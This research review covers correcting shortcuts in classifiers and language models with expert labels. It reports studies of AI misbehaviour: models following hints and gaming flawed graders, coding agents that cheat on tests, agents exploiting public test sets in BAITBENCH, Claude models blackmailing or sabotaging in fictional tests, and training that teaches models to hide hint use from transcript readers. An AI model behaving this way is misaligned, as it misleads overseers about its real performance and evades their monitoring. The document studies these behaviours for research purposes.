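Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of 1,000 ordinary X-rays and changes its answer on 3% of 1,000 edited ones, and an audit of 50 edits finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its error is about 18%, and most of that comes from the margins for sampling error. The limits in the Waterbirds experiment were also far above the measured error, at 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was under 2%.

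The limit does not cover cues that nobody edited, images in which several cues change at once, or groups containing only images where a cue misleads. It also assumes that approval doesn't depend on the content of the image. If a reviewer tends to reject valid edits of difficult cases, the approved ones will make the classifier look better than it is. The audit must also be free of errors and use images that were not used to find the cues or train the model.

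All the audits in Alavi's experiments were automatic, using the known contents of artificial images where possible and a second AI model elsewhere. Some of the programs that approved edits were very unreliable. In one comparison, a network learned to make edits that changed the classifier's predictions, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was used to check whether the bird was still recognisable. CLIP approved 92.2% of the edits that had altered the bird. It also relied on backgrounds, so it partly shared the shortcut it was supposed to help correct.

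A radiologist is unlikely to mistake a painted-over lung for an intact one. The formula for the error limit also applies to human verdicts, because it depends on how often the verdicts are wrong, not who gives them. But it assumes that errors are equally common for all diagnoses and cues, and a radiologist's mistakes would probably be concentrated in patients with faint signs of disease. An error-free audit is also hard to arrange because radiologists often disagree about the diagnosis itself.

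A hospital could estimate its own error rate by mixing in some edits known to be bad, such as pneumonia X-rays in which software has replaced the lungs with a healthy patient's. The share the radiologist approves would show how often such edits get through. To work out δ, the hospital would also need to know how often its editing software makes this kind of mistake.

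## Correcting labelled shortcuts in language models

A language model writes its answer instead of choosing from a short list of labels, which gives it more ways to take a shortcut. If a doctor asks whether a patient has pneumonia, the model may answer yes because the question suggested it. A model trained on people's ratings may write long, neatly formatted answers because raters tended to prefer them. A model that writes software may produce code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

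Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define a shortcut of this kind by what happens when its source is removed. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes only while a hint or a flaw in the grading is present. They created three cases with maths problems:

- The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is correct.
- The number of each question in the training data is also its answer.
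- The program that grades answers during training accepts any number divisible by five, as well as the right one.

In the first two cases, the researchers remove the hint from the prompt and see whether the answer becomes wrong. In the third, they remove the flaw from the grader and grade the same answer again. Both are cue-swap tests.

### Marks that replace the mask

An expert could mask the professor's opinion, but not the length or formatting of an answer, because the model produces those itself. Masking the software tests would remove part of the task. Agreement with the user is hard to mask because it depends on how the answer relates to the user's opinion, which may be right.

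Editing the text, as crowd workers did with film reviews and UNMASK does automatically, has the same limit, because an editor can remove only cues that are in the input. SHIFT and concept ablation fine-tuning avoid the problem by having people judge a model's internal features. Other methods use marks that a person can write or choose:

| Mark | The expert's task | What the training procedure receives |
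|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Say why "pneumonia" is the right answer | Text for the model to write along with its answer |
| Named feature | Say that the doctor's guess should not count | An instruction to ignore the guess, paired with the right answer |
| Preference | Choose the better of two answers | A pair in which one answer should score higher |
| Critique | Explain what was wrong with an answer | The explanation, often with a corrected answer |
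| Flagged transcript | Mark a session in which the model cheated | An example to drop, penalise or replace |

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it does not reliably reveal shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read a small model's reasoning and flag the shortcuts. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and GPT-4o scored 0.60 to 0.64 on the three kinds of maths shortcut.

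One method for detecting shortcuts interrupts the model's reasoning after each step and measures how certain the model already is of its answer. A model that is nearly certain from the start has probably not worked the answer out. The method scored 0.73 to 0.91 on maths, but on programming problems with an open hint it scored 0.633, hardly better than GPT-4o's 0.627. An expert who only reads transcripts would probably miss many shortcuts too.

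### Written explanations

In an early test, *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, to write a short explanation before each answer. They used explanations that ordinary annotators had already written for existing datasets. An annotator might explain that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather without mentioning any spurious cue, so the method doesn't require anyone to know what the cue is.

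For each run, the researchers selected 1,000 training examples in which a cue, such as text length or a plural first noun, always matched the label. They did not select the test examples this way. The table gives test accuracy after training without a planted cue, then the average after training with one.

| Task | Trained on answers only | Trained on explanations and answers | Reduction in the drop |
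|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more sensible sentence | 97.0% → 91.9% | 95.6% → 91.7% | 1.2 points |
| Check a factual claim | 84.2% → 69.1% | 85.0% → 79.1% | 9.1 points |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 91.6% → 71.4% | 89.2% → 84.4% | 15.4 points |
| Recognise offensive posts | 79.0% → 67.9% | 75.0% → 70.4% | 6.5 points |

The last column overstates the benefit for offensive posts, because the model trained on explanations started four points lower. With a cue in the training data, its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. It also kept most of the shortcut when length was the cue, as the correlation between length and the model's answers fell only from 0.77 to 0.67.

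Ludan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by shuffling them among examples with the same label, so that each one supported the right answer but discussed the wrong text. On two tasks, shuffled explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the correct ones. Most of the gain therefore depended on what the annotators had written, unlike the gain from HINT in visual question answering.

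Explanations written by GPT-3 worked almost as well as human ones. The researchers gave it ten human examples and the correct answers, and had it explain the rest of the training set. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 on sentence pairs, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

The method worked less well on small models. The smallest version of GPT-3 gained 1.8 points on average, while the largest gained 6.9. In a test that varied the strength of one cue, explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. All these experiments added explanations while the model was first learning the task, so they tested whether explanations prevent shortcuts rather than correct them.

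### Naming the feature to ignore

Focus Instruction Tuning, a method from Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, trains a model to follow instructions about which features to use. Suppose a text describes a job interview with a man and a woman, and the question is who asked about engineering. The training target depends on the instruction:

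- If the instruction is to ignore gender or to focus on the text, the target is the answer that the text supports.
- If the instruction is to focus on gender, the target is the stereotyped answer.
- If there is no such instruction, the target is again the answer that the text supports.

The stereotyped targets teach the model to change its behaviour when the instruction changes. Without them, it could learn the right answers and ignore the instructions.

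Lamb and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a dataset of questions about nine social characteristics. They trained the models on six characteristics and tested them on all nine. The models followed instructions about the three unseen characteristics roughly as well as those about the other six. In another test, the cue was the genre of a text, such as travel writing or fiction. On genres not in the training data, the models were right more than 80% of the time when the instruction was to focus on meaning or ignore genre. General knowledge scores fell by at most 0.8 points.

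The labels came from the datasets and from rules for combining their examples, not from experts who had reviewed a model's mistakes. The results are still encouraging, because they suggest that a model can learn the general skill of ignoring a named feature. But someone has to know the feature and name it in the prompt. The model can also still use the shortcut, since the same training teaches it to give the stereotyped answer on request.

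### Preferences and reward models

Developers often train language models on preferences, each recording which of two answers a person or program judged better. A preference can reflect qualities that no mask could capture, but it doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the model can learn to favour an incidental quality, such as length, instead of the one that made the answer better.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared three training methods on data with planted patterns of this kind, using Llama models of three sizes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains the model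 on answers individually marked as good or bad.

The table gives average accuracy when the pattern affected 10% of the training data, then 90%.

| Task | Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Contain an irrelevant word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths | Are always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
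| Questions about a passage | Come from late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage | Are always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Irrelevant words and dates made little difference. Accuracy dropped most when SFT used mostly "no answer" examples, as expected, since SFT directly trains the model to copy that response. Accuracy changed least with DPO, but SFT was usually more accurate on questions about passages. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task.

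This evidence is about how shortcuts enter a model, not how to correct them. The patterns were planted using rules, and nobody marked them as spurious for the training procedure. The accuracy scores also don't show whether a model relied on a pattern. Finding that out would require a cue-swap test.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used such a test during training. They worked on reward models, which score answers and can then guide the training of a language model. A reward model normally learns from preference pairs by minimising

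−log σ(m), where m = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer,

and σ converts the margin m into a probability. DynaCF edits the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content, then scores it again. It gives each pair the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for edits that make the rejected answer score higher. If removing the formatting lowers the margin from 0.9 to 0.5, s is 0.4 and the pair's weight is 0.6. If the margin falls to −0.2, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

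One benchmark includes hard comparisons in which surface features are a poor guide to the better answer. On these, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model chose the worse answer more often than not before the correction and did no better than chance after it.

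When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons was 38.5%, lower than the 41.3% it reached without correction. An untrained reward model has not yet developed the shortcuts that the weights are meant to counteract. Software made all the edits here, but an expert's marks could also go out of date if the model changes after the review.

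### Critiques of an agent's mistakes

Unlike a preference, a critique gives the reason for a judgement. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested critiques on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks involved airline and retail customer service, and shopping in a simulated online store. A larger model reviewed every step and, for each mistake, wrote a critique and the action the agent should have taken.

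The researchers then trained agents either on the corrected actions alone or on the critiques followed by the corrected actions. Adding the critiques raised the share of completed tasks by 8.4 percentage points on average across eight combinations of agent and task. One combination gained 27 points, and the other seven gained 5.6 on average. Training on critiques alone worked better than training on corrections alone when the training examples for both included the mistake.

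The reviewer's knowledge mattered more than detailed instructions on how to review. The reviewer could normally see information hidden from the agent, such as the correct actions and how the task would be graded. When the reviewer lacked this information, the trained agents' task completion rate was 7.5 points lower on average. A human expert might also need to know how a task can be cheated to write a useful critique.

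In this study, Zeng and colleagues used a model as the "expert" and measured task completion. They did not test whether the agents took fewer shortcuts, so the results support using critiques to teach agents but are not direct evidence about removing a cue.

### Ignoring hints that are right

Consistency training comes closer to correcting a known shortcut. It gives a trained model the same question with and without a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B", and trains it to respond the same way to both. Like a counterexample, the pair changes the cue but keeps the target response the same.

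*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first trains the model to repeat the answer it gave without the hint. The second matches the model's internal activations, and the third matches its attention to the question. The fourth, rate matching, rewards the model for choosing the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. The hints came from templates and most of the training targets came from the models' own behaviour, so the study used no expert labels.

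All four versions made the models follow wrong hints less often on new questions. On Gemma, two versions cut this behaviour by at least three-quarters and the other two by about half. The effect was weaker on five kinds of cue that were not in the training data, such as a misleading earlier answer in the conversation.

**Correct hints also had less influence after the correction.** The researchers took questions that a model got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before the correction, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterwards, both rates fell sharply, by about the same amount. A doctor's opinion, unlike a hospital's marker, often contains real evidence, so a model that ignores all such opinions may reject good advice.

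Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose the training targets. The models then kept more of their response to good hints but resisted bad hints less. None of the variants taught a model to distinguish good hints from bad ones.

**The correction depended on where the hint appeared.** In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers put it at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Training with hints in four places made the answer-matching version work for hints at the end too, but on Llama it halved the effect for hints at the beginning.

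The training weakened the hint's effect, but the corrected models still used the original mechanism. Earlier research had identified a few attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) that carry hints to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values without the hint, 60% to 91% of the corrected models' remaining hint-related errors disappeared. Resetting random heads fixed at most 12%.

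Consistency training can also make shortcuts harder to find. If the target is the full response that a model gave without the hint, the model learns to stop both following the hint and mentioning it, so people who flag transcripts lose useful evidence. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduced the rate-matching version to avoid this. On unseen kinds of hint, this version reduced hint-following about as much as a standard method, and the models still mentioned the hint nearly as often as before.

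### Whether a behavioural correction carries over

Developers also retrain models to stop broader kinds of misbehaviour, and it is again unclear how well the corrections generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional tests in which Anthropic's Claude models could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. These tests have no planted cue, so the work is only analogous to shortcut correction.

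The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table gives the share of tests in which it then misbehaved. A token is a word or part of one.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
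| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good actions alone helped surprisingly little, even though the situations were very similar to the test. Adding the reasons helped much more. The advice examples worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, although in them the user faces the dilemma, not Claude.

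The training sets differed more clearly on a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A classifier that has memorised the X-rays a radiologist marked creates the same problem.

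The comparison does not prove that the reasons caused the transfer, because the advice examples also covered different situations from the test-like ones, and that variety could explain part of the result. The quality of the responses clearly mattered. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave, and skipping this step raised misbehaviour on the original tests to 19%. Claude models wrote and revised the advice, so the study does not show what experts' explanations would achieve.

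A model's earlier training can also affect how a correction generalises. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and found that they still misbehaved in some contexts after ordinary safety training.

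### Shortcuts that agents take today

Agents still often take obvious shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to build models that predict values in a table. The agents could check their score on a public test set but never saw a second, hidden one. Each task contained a shortcut that raised only the public score.

In one task, several rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. The value to predict was

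y = part that depends on the features + fixed amount for that source + noise.

The same sources appeared in the training and public test data, so an agent could look up a source's average instead of predicting the value from the features. The hidden test had new sources, so the lookup doesn't work there. A large gap between the public and hidden scores therefore reveals the shortcut, much as a cue-swap test would.

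| Shortcut | Runs that used it |
|---|---|
| Look up other rows from the same source | 82.5% |
| Copy the value from a nearly identical training row | 72.5% |
| Fit the public answers when the labels are random | 16.3% |

Overall, the agents used a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer agents may behave differently.

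A warning in the prompt against these shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but most other agents changed little. Having agents assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs with a clear shortcut contained signs that the agent had recognised it, such as naming it or questioning the method, so lack of awareness was not the main problem. An expert's note that only points out the shortcut may therefore not stop an agent from using it.

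Two language models judged which runs counted as cheating and agreed on 93.6% of them, and the researchers checked these judgements against human annotations. Prasad and colleagues have released annotated transcripts of the cheating so that others can compare remedies, but they did not retrain any agents on them. A direct test of expert labels could start from these transcripts. Experts would flag the runs that looked up rows from the same source and explain what was wrong, and developers would retrain an agent on those labels and explanations. The gap between the agent's public and hidden scores on the task with nearly identical rows would show whether the correction had carried over to a shortcut that nobody flagged.
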